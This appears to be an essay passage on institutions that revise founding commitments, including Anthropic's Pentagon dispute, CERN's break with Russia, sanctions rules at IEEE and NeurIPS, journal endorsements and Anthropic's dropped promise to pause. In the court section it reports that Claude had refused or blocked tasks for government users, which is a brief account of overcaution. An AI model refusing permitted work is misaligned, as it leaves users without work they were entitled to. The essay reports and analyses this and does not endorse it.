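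In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. Unlike the objection to surveillance, the objection to autonomous weapons would no longer apply once Claude became reliable, so Anthropic was promising less than Google had in 2018. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." But it loosened another of its early promises, its own safety policy, the same year.

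On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the department shut a supplier out of its systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from commercial dealings with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

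The government objected to a supplier having a say in how the military used its product, and its case did not depend on wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the Pentagon had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the military, "not a tech company."

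The argument is strongest in an emergency, when a commander cannot wait for a company to interpret its terms. Thayer (2026) made a version of it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but not keep control over lawful uses of technology that operations depend on. Anthropic agreed in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon could choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, so the courts had to decide whether the government could go further and blacklist a supplier that refused those terms.

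### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation during a war and described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts' final rulings also conflicted. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

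| | District court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |
| Who can pose a risk under the law used | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | It cannot reach or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it | It builds restrictions into the model beforehand, and these had blocked tasks for government users |
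| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice | The government should have given it before acting | Prompt notice afterwards, with a chance to respond, was enough |

The conflict comes partly from the difference between the laws, since "any person" describes an honest supplier better than "an adversary" does. The judges also disagreed about the evidence. Katsas relied on occasions when Claude had refused requests from government users. Lin looked at one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

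Lin had better evidence on motive. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance. In its memorandum justifying the designation, it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The government answered that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, but that is hard to reconcile with Michael still trying to buy the product.

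The appeals judges had voiced their disagreement in May. Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," while Karen LeCraft Henderson saw "a spectacular overreach by the government," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so Rao's worry applies equally to the companies that signed. Henderson dissented from the September ruling, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

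### What the refusal cost

Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of doing business with it. Lin's ruling limited the damage, because contractors may still use Claude outside their Pentagon work and other agencies may still buy it. By April, agencies including NASA had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws.

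Google gave up a small contract in 2018, and the government did not penalize it. The government did penalize Anthropic, because the military already relied on Claude and because Hegseth, as he told the company, had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A company that wants to limit military use therefore risks the least by doing so before the military depends on its product, or when its competitors insist on the same limits.

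Some employees of those competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, as did former military leaders and 149 former judges. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

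## Taking sides in wars, sanctions and elections

A scientific body that does no military work can still take a side in a war by deciding which scientists to admit. It can also enforce one government's sanctions or tell readers how to vote. Few scientific organizations have a written rule against any of this. Most rely on custom, such as Merton's norm that nationality should not count, so members who object have no written rule to cite.

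### The defeated powers after 1918

After the First World War, Allied scientists shut their former enemies out of international science. Between October 1918 and July 1919, delegates from twelve Allied nations met in London, Paris and Brussels and founded the International Research Council to run international science through a separate union for each discipline. They excluded Germany, Austria, Bulgaria and what remained of the Ottoman Empire, and banned the German language from congresses, as Fox recounts in *The International Research Council and Its Unions, 1919-1931*. Émile Picard, the French mathematician who led the Council, did much to shape this policy.

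The delegates in London declared that the defeated powers must first renounce the methods that had led to wartime atrocities. They held scholars partly responsible, because the German signatories of the 1914 manifesto had denied that their army committed crimes in Belgium. Many also wanted to end Germany's prewar dominance in scientific organization and publishing. The argument about the manifesto concerned the actions of individuals, but the Council excluded whole countries. It shut out Edmund Landau, a liberal mathematician at Göttingen, on the same terms as the men who had signed.

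Countries that had stayed neutral in the war could join the Council but had not written its rules. The Netherlands joined despite its close ties with German and Austrian science. Ernst Cohen, a Utrecht chemist and president of the chemists' union from 1925 to 1928, served it loyally while working to relax the ban. The leaders of the physicists' union informally agreed to leave it dormant until Germans could join, according to Mapping Ignorance's *International scientific institutions between war and peace*. In September 1925 the physicist Niels Bohr and his brother Harald, a mathematician, told an official of the Rockefeller Foundation that the Scandinavian countries would probably leave if the boycott continued. They said that "scientifically, the Germans are as important to us as any nation."

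The brothers' interview appears in Siegmund-Schultze (2011), *Opposition to the Boycott of German Mathematics in the Early 1920s*, which also documents opposition in the United States, which had helped found the Council. American delegates had offered to hold the 1924 congress of mathematicians in New York, but most American mathematicians and politicians would not support a congress that excluded the defeated powers, and it moved to Toronto. G. H. Hardy of England and Oswald Veblen of the United States stayed away in protest. In Toronto the American delegation called for an end to the exclusions, and the Italian, Danish, Dutch, Swedish, Norwegian and British delegations supported the call, according to the University of Seville's *Mathematics knows no other homeland than the realm of culture*.

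The Council repealed the exclusion at an extraordinary meeting in June 1926, after the Locarno agreements of 1925 had begun a reconciliation between France and Germany. Any member of the League of Nations could now join, and Germany entered the League that September. In 1918 the Allied scientists had demanded that their enemies renounce certain methods, but the Council readmitted them on the basis of League membership, which did not show what German scientists now thought of the war.

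The German government then failed to persuade its leading scholars to join. The organizer of the 1928 Bologna congress had opened it to every nation, but Ludwig Bieberbach, a nationalist mathematician, stayed away, partly because the program included an excursion to land that Italy had taken from Austria. Other Germans attended and received a standing ovation. In 1930 the chemists' union elected Fritz Haber, who had signed the manifesto and pioneered gas warfare, as vice-president. The next year a federation of independent unions replaced the Council, whose authority Fox describes as "terminally undermined."

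Siegmund-Schultze concludes that indignant nationalists on both sides prolonged the boycott. The boycott produced no renunciation from German scholars and left them with a grievance that lasted several years after the rule ended.

### CERN and Russia

CERN had a stronger founding text than the Council, but on a different subject. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, in force from 1954) states that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements," and the same article requires it to share its results. The convention also bars staff from taking instructions from any government. It does not require CERN to cooperate with every country or stay neutral between them. It provides for collaboration among European states and lets the CERN Council, where each member state has one vote, arrange cooperation with others.

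CERN earned its reputation as a bridge between hostile countries mostly through practice. It made a formal agreement with the Soviet Union in 1967, and cooperation lasted through the rest of the Cold War. Russia later supplied one of CERN's detectors with parts made from more than a million brass shell casings that the Soviet Navy had kept since the Second World War. Russia was never a member, but as an observer it could attend Council sessions. Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Council began to cut these ties.

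| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | The Council suspends Russia's observer status and rules out new collaborations |
| 25 March 2022 | The Council endorses a halt to exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus, and stops admitting new researchers from their institutions |
| 16 June 2022 | The Council declares that it intends to end the agreement with Russia when it expires |
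| Spring 2023 | The experimental teams stop naming Russian institutes in the author lists of their papers |
| December 2023 | The Council confirms that the agreements with Russia and Belarus will lapse |
| 27 June 2024 | Cooperation with Belarus ends |
| 30 November 2024 | Cooperation with Russia ends |

In its first resolution, CERN (2022) recalled that it was founded after the Second World War to bring nations together for peaceful science, and reasoned that aggression "runs against the values for which the Organization stands." All 23 member states had supported a United Nations resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had been an associate member of CERN since 2016. The Council also cited the convention's ban on military work, but that ban applies to CERN's own work, and Russian participation does not make a physics experiment military.

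The Council had a better argument on 25 March, when it condemned Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion. These institutes were CERN's own partners, and they had taken a side, as the German signatories had in 1914. CERN's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) shows that the Council still let the agreement run its term. The agreement would have renewed automatically for another five years unless one side gave six months' notice, so the Council had to give notice to end it but could do so without breaking it.

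About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, which has its own agreement with CERN. Estimates of how many people lost their place when cooperation ended range from more than 400, in Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*, to 500, in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. About 90 could stay because they found posts at institutions elsewhere. Others who had been based in Geneva for years lost their visas along with their connection to CERN. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but could use CERN's data for another year to finish their theses.

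The International Research Council had judged scientists by their country, but CERN judged them by their employer, so a Russian physicist with a job in Hamburg could continue working with CERN. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research, told *Physics Today* that colleagues had looked for posts for a few dozen scientists who could not or would not go home, some of whom had signed statements against the Russian government. This was fairer than the council's 1919 rule, though it did little for opponents of the war who had to stay in Russia. CERN also had to replace the 2.3 million Swiss francs a year that Russia had contributed toward running the experiments and, by Mnich's estimate, 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades.

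The Dubna institute kept its place. CERN's spokesperson, Arnaud Marsollier, told Swissinfo that it is an international organization similar to CERN. It has sixteen member countries, but critics consider its international status a formality. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of CERN's experiments, pointed out that Russia supplies nearly 80 percent of the institute's budget and 93 percent of its employees, and that it works with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for helping the military. In mid-June 2024 Vladimir Putin visited Dubna and praised the joint work of science and industry as crucial to Russia's security.

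Later that month the Council voted on whether to end the Dubna agreement. Ending it required the votes of two-thirds of all member states, or 16 of the 23, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. Many countries abstained, and Swissinfo found that only Hungary had clearly opposed ending the agreement. Hungary's delegate, László Lengyel, said the country simply wanted to continue a research collaboration that worked well. The agreement therefore survived without needing majority support. Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, wrote that the restrictions of March 2022 remained in place, so the partners can't begin new projects together or add new people from Dubna.

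Some CERN scientists opposed the break with Russia. Hannes Jung, a retired physicist from the German laboratory DESY who works on a CERN experiment, helped found the Science4Peace Forum in spring 2022 to promote science as a force for peace. Opponents argue that CERN abandoned the role people admired it for, just when contact between the countries had become rare. Sasha Glazov, a DESY physicist who grew up in Dubna, was inspired as a student by a summer school that CERN ran jointly with the institute. He expects young Russians who lose such chances to turn to China or to work that helps the Russian military. The Russian foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated," according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024).

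Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union and its successor states, supported the break. "It's a hot war," he said, and he expected relations to resume when it ended. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because the Soviet Union was also fighting a hot war in Afghanistan while it cooperated with CERN, although Afghanistan was not an associate member with its own physicists there. German scholars refused their invitation in 1926, which gives some reason to doubt that relations will resume quickly.

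Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Russia still takes part in ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. Russia is a full member of ITER by treaty and supplies parts of the machine, so Europe could not wait for an agreement to expire. Their legal forms explain much of the difference between the two projects. Both are peaceful, and the argument that science should not do business with an aggressor could be made against either.

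### Sanctions on reviewers and authors

CERN's member states chose to act against Russia, while scientific societies in the United States have restricted Chinese researchers because they thought the law required it. The societies have twice read the law too broadly.

In May 2019 the American government put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 affiliates under export controls, which restrict the supply of American technology. On 29 May the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society based in New York that publishes many of the leading journals in its field, barred Huawei employees from editing or reviewing papers. The next day the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with the society's publishing division, according to SiliconIndia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. The society withdrew the rule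 on 2 June.

In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) explained that the society had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from legal penalties and had then asked the government how far the controls reached. The government answered that they did not cover the society's publishing. Moura described the society as "non-political" and committed to free exchange, but that commitment would have been easier to believe if the society had asked before excluding anyone. It had reason to ask, because in 2004 the government had reversed a ruling that would have made journals get permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, and the society's own journals had benefited.

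The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences, run by a nonprofit foundation in California, made the same mistake on a larger scale. On 23 March 2026 the organizers published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under American sanctions and linked to a government search tool covering many lists. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the rule, taken literally, excluded Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Baptista, also of Reuters, reported that earlier rules had covered only the Treasury's list of "Specially Designated Nationals." The Treasury often uses that list against militants and drug traffickers, and Americans are barred from almost all business with anyone on it.

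Researchers called for a boycott, and some refused to review papers. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would no longer count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when judging applications for its funding. The organizers apologized later that day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said it had never meant to restrict anyone beyond what the law required. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only people and institutions on the narrower list, because American law treats reviewing, editing and publishing their work as a prohibited service. The page attributes the list to an office of the State Department, although the office is part of the Treasury.

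The explanation is plausible, since the earlier and later rules match and the foundation had nothing to gain from losing Chinese authors. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that in the previous year China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the conference, and that Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

The correction did not undo the harm. The Chinese association, which had accused the conference of politicizing science, added to the harm by keeping its own penalty after the apology, and that penalty fell on Chinese researchers. One scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers.

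Even the corrected rule leaves an international conference subject to one country's foreign policy. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, accepted that organizers must obey the law but wanted to know whether they had sought government exemptions, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). Others suggested moving the foundation abroad. That would remove one government's control, but any host country can impose sanctions, and American members and sponsors would still have to obey American law.

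### Endorsing a candidate

Scientific journals had more freedom in 2020, because no law or treaty required them to say anything about the American presidential election. We Rep STEM's *Nature endorses Joe Biden* reported that *Scientific American* endorsed Biden on 15 September because of Donald Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic. It was the magazine's first endorsement in 175 years. On 8 October the *New England Journal of Medicine* published its first editorial of this kind in 208 years. It called the country's leaders "dangerously incompetent" and urged voters to remove them, but did not endorse Biden. *Nature* endorsed him the following week and called Trump's record "shameful," according to an article in *Scientific American*.

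*Nature*'s editors objected to Trump's handling of the pandemic and to his travel bans and "America first" foreign policy. A research journal can offer evidence about vaccines and masks, but it has less authority on foreign policy, except where a policy restricts scientists' travel or cooperation. The editors broke no rule of their own, since they had endorsed Barack Obama in 2012, as CAMD's *'Science is political'* notes. *Scientific American* had gone much longer without endorsing a candidate. Its break with that record had looked like an exception for the pandemic, but it endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024 as well.

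Floyd Zhang, a researcher at Stanford's business school, tested how such endorsements affect readers' trust. Zhang published the experiment's plan in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing afterwards which results to report. Zhang randomly chose which of the 4,260 participants would learn that *Nature* had endorsed Biden. In *Political Endorsements and Trust in Science during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Zhang (2021) set out to measure their trust in the journal, whether they wanted its information about COVID-19, and how they received its reports on other subjects, and to compare the effects on people who preferred Trump and people who preferred Biden.

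| | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in *Nature* | Fell sharply | Rose slightly; mostly not statistically significant |
| Requests for *Nature* articles on vaccine efficacy | Fell substantially | No comparable fall |
| Trust in scientists in general | Fell | Rose slightly at most |
| Opinion of the two candidates | Little evidence of change | Little evidence of change |

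Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, concluded that endorsements can undermine and polarize confidence in the journals that make them. Nature had objected to Trump's handling of the pandemic, but its endorsement led his supporters to request fewer articles about the vaccines. This is the most worrying result because it concerns what people did as well as what they said.

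The experiment overstates the effect in one way, because it told people about an endorsement most of them would never have noticed. It also provides little evidence about whether *Nature* influenced the election, because Zhang registered the study in August 2021, nine months after the vote, when few people had reason to reconsider the candidates. But the experiment is strong evidence of how partisans react when they hear of an endorsement. Scientific journals' endorsements are likely to reach more partisans now that politicians and commentators publicize them.

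*Nature*'s editors replied in March 2023 that they would endorse candidates again "when the occasion demands it." They argued that inaction also does harm and that speaking out becomes important when candidates have caused harm, dismiss facts and threaten scholars' independence. The Washington Policy Center, an advocacy group, argued in *Editors of the journal Nature follow the evidence except when it is politically inconvenient* that an editorial that changes no votes and damages the journal's credibility does more harm than silence. Zhang also told The Washington Times (2023) that the data did not support the editors' argument about the harm of inaction.

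That counts against the editors' decision if they hoped to affect the result. If they thought they had a duty to state their judgement whatever its effect, an experiment on readers can't show that they were wrong, though it can show what harm came from acting on that duty. *Science shouldn't be political* proposes a stricter test in its abstract, under which scientists should generally stay out of politics unless the benefit to science outweighs the lost trust. The paper accepts that this happens only in rare cases. The editors of *Nature* have not published an estimate of the benefit or the loss of trust.

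### Universities that stopped taking positions

Many American universities have recently moved the other way and adopted a rule of silence. The rule comes from the University of Chicago, where students occupied the administration building in 1966 over the university's cooperation with the military draft. In 1967, the university's president appointed a committee under the law professor Harry Kalven to advise on political and social action.

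The Kalven report described a university as "the home and sponsor of critics" and left criticism to individual professors and students. The committee reasoned that a university cannot reach a collective position without overriding those who disagree, and that an official view would discourage them from speaking. It allowed two exceptions. A university should defend itself when society threatens its mission or free inquiry, and it may have to weigh social values when it acts as a property owner or employer. Chicago later relied on the report when it refused to sell investments linked to the killings in Darfur, a decision that angered many of its students and faculty.

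For more than fifty years, few other universities adopted neutrality policies. Harvard's president declared in 2022 that the university stood with the people of Ukraine. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza, university presidents issued statements that donors, politicians, students and professors criticized as late, weak or one-sided. By January 2024 the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania had resigned after a hostile hearing in Congress on antisemitism. That May Harvard announced that it would no longer issue official statements on public matters that do not directly affect its core function. Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for a wider range of opinion at universities, counted 148 American colleges with neutrality policies at the end of 2024, 140 of which had adopted them after the Hamas attack.

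Critics charge that universities embraced neutrality only when speaking out began to hurt them, and the dates support this. Harvard's leaders could have followed the Kalven report in 2022, when a statement on Ukraine did them no harm. Supporters reply that the war in Gaza exposed an existing problem, because a university that comments on one war has to explain its silence about the next. Both accounts can be true, and protests had also prompted the Kalven committee to meet.

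The federal government has since tied universities' funding to neutrality. In March 2025 Columbia University promised greater institutional neutrality, among other concessions, after the Trump administration cancelled $400 million of the university's grants and contracts. That October the administration offered nine universities preferential access to federal money if they accepted terms that included official silence on most political events. MIT refused. Such conditions are harder to reconcile with the reasoning of Kalven's committee, which wanted universities to stay quiet so that their members could speak freely. The committee also expected universities to resist outside pressure on free inquiry, as Harvard did in April 2025 when it publicly rejected the administration's demands over its hiring, admissions and teaching and sued to recover its research funding.

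## The arguments that recur and how to test them

Harvard's leaders adopted official silence after speaking out had begun to harm the university, and critics concluded that the harm was the reason. Critics say much the same about most reversals, and organizations answer with six kinds of argument, each of which depends on something outsiders can try to check.

| Argument | Earlier case | What it depends on |
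|---|---|---|
| The purpose is unchanged and only the means differ | Harvard now licenses health patents that it once dedicated to the public, and maintains that public benefit still comes before income | Whether the new means serve the purpose as well as the old |
| The work costs more than donors will give | OpenAI's leaders decided in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computers | Whether anyone seriously asked the donors, and whether the purpose requires work on that scale |
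| Rivals will do it worse | Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons while arguing that democracies should lead in AI | What the rivals would do if the organization held back |
| The danger or the technology has changed | Physicists withheld papers on fission once a chain reaction looked possible | Whether there is a new fact, and when it became known |
| The promise never meant that | Ilya Sutskever wrote in 2016 that the "Open" in OpenAI's name did not require sharing the science | What people who relied on the promise understood by it |
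| An outside power forced it | The IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers because it thought export controls required this | Whether the order covered the case and left a choice |

In *Accounts* (1968), the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman divided the explanations people give for questionable conduct into excuses and justifications. People who make excuses admit the act was wrong but deny full responsibility, while people who offer justifications accept responsibility but deny the act was wrong. A soldier might justify killing, for example, by saying the dead were enemies who deserved it.

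Most of the six arguments are usually justifications. Google's executives, for example, did not apologize for dropping the pledge on weapons, and the physicists thought secrecy was right. The appeal to an outside power is an excuse, as when the IEEE said it valued free exchange and had restricted it only to protect its volunteers from penalties. The argument from cost can be either, depending on whether the leaders regret the change. Leaders who claim that the promise never meant that are offering neither, because they deny there is anything to explain.

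Excuses and justifications need different checks. With an excuse, an outsider can ask whether the organization had a choice, and should expect it to return to its commitment when the pressure ends. The IEEE did so as soon as the government had clarified its rules. With a justification, an outsider can ask whether the new course is better than the old one, and should expect the organization to apply the same reasoning where it stands to lose. Leaders often blend the two. A company may say that its rivals left it no choice and also that its decision is good for the world, and a listener who accepts the excuse may never examine the justification.

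### Anthropic's promise to pause

The argument from rivals is the hardest of the six to check, because it depends on what other people would do. Anthropic made this argument at length in 2026, when it withdrew a promise to pause its work if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic made that promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, two years after the company's founding. The promise concerned safety rather than openness, nonprofit status or neutrality. It is therefore a founding commitment only in a loose sense, though Anthropic used it like one. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of its recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice.

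The policy used "if-then" rules. If a model reached a certain ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building models it could not control.

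The promise always had an exception, in a footnote. In the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic would then press the American government to act. Williams and Freund think many people took the promise as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

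On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits the promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time*, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." He also argued that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

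In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, its tests could no longer show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone, since the research institute RAND judged that defending a model against the most capable spy agencies was "currently not possible." Anthropic thus combined the argument from rivals with a claim that the technology had outrun the rules and a complaint about an outside power. It also used a version of "the promise never meant that" by saying it had always planned the policy as "a living document."

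Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of publication. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls public but not "hard commitments." Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it is going ahead. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it. Anthropic also promised unconditionally to keep its existing ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

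Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. According to its version log (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that the company "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks fit. A company always has that freedom, so stating it commits Anthropic to nothing. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The log lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current.

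### When the argument from rivals holds

Staying in the race is safer only if it lowers the risk from rivals by more than the organization's own work adds. Suppose rivals would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic dropped out. If it stays, its published safety methods, its example and its lobbying reduce this to 8 percent, while its own models add 1 percentage point. The total risk falls from 10 percent to about 9, so Anthropic should stay.

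These figures are invented, and small changes to them reverse the answer. Amodei says a leading company has more influence on the others but concedes that it also "accelerates the field." If the extra competition made rivals hurry, adding 1.5 points to the risk they pose, Anthropic's presence would lower that risk by only half a point, less than its own models add. The acceleration is real. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

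The promise to pause also applied only when safeguards lagged, which is when Anthropic's models would be most dangerous. If lagging safeguards raised the models' contribution to the risk from 1 percentage point to 3, the total risk would be 11 percent and stopping would be safer. Someone can therefore believe that the world is better off with Anthropic in the race and still want it to stop when its safeguards lag.

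A company can also pause without dropping out. If a six-week delay reduced Anthropic's influence by a tenth, the risk from rivals would rise from 8 percent to 8.2 percent. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from Anthropic's own models by more than 0.2 percentage points.

The argument from rivals also requires that a conditional promise be unavailable. Anthropic could promise to pause only when pausing would not hand the lead to someone reckless. Suppose two situations are possible. In one, reckless rivals are close behind, and the figures are the same as before. In the other, rivals have strong safeguards or are far behind, and they pose a 4 percent risk whatever Anthropic does.

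| Policy | Reckless rivals close behind | Rivals careful or far behind | Average, if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pause | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Never pause | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| Pause only if rivals are careful or far behind | 9% | 4% | 6.5% |

The conditional promise is at least as good as the others in both situations. The argument from rivals is therefore a reason to drop an unconditional promise to pause, but Anthropic's promise had been conditional since 2023. If a reckless competitor had caught up, Anthropic could have invoked the condition in the footnote.

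An appendix to Version 3.0 still contains conditional promises. Anthropic will delay its work if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it, or "strong evidence" that all close competitors have strong safeguards and it does not. The promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. The main change is the default when the evidence is unclear. Under the old policy Anthropic would pause unless it had a case for going ahead, and now it will go ahead unless it has a case for pausing. In the example, someone who could not tell the two situations apart would find always pausing and never pausing equally good. The choice then depends on guesses about rivals, and a company in the race has a motive to guess that they are reckless and close.

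Anthropic argues that the evidence will usually be unclear. In June 2026 it said that a pause would work only if several well-resourced laboratories in different countries stopped under the same conditions and could check on each other. Its reason, quoted in Quartz, was that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos." The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* notes that somebody would also have to decide what triggers a pause and what lifts it. This is a good argument against promises that depend on what rivals are doing in secret, but a weaker one against promises that depend on Anthropic's own safeguards, which the company can inspect whenever it likes.

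### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund say their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative." They feared that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a public promise. A pause would also have shown governments that a company with much to lose thought the danger serious. They doubt that a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would have the same effect. They also feared that other companies might weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Eleven companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by then.

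They came to view the policy more favorably after studying it closely, particularly because they thought the Roadmap and the Risk Reports would make Anthropic more transparent. They also thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to play down how much risk its models added. The old thresholds had a similar flaw because they gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed one. Anthropic also had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

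On honesty, they replied that they were less worried about losing the promise partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But if informed observers never believed the promise, the people who trusted Anthropic because of it were those who knew less, and they have the strongest complaint. Semafor quotes a board member who wrote that the new policy allows flexible responses instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast." That image supports the critics, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing that he would want to be untied.

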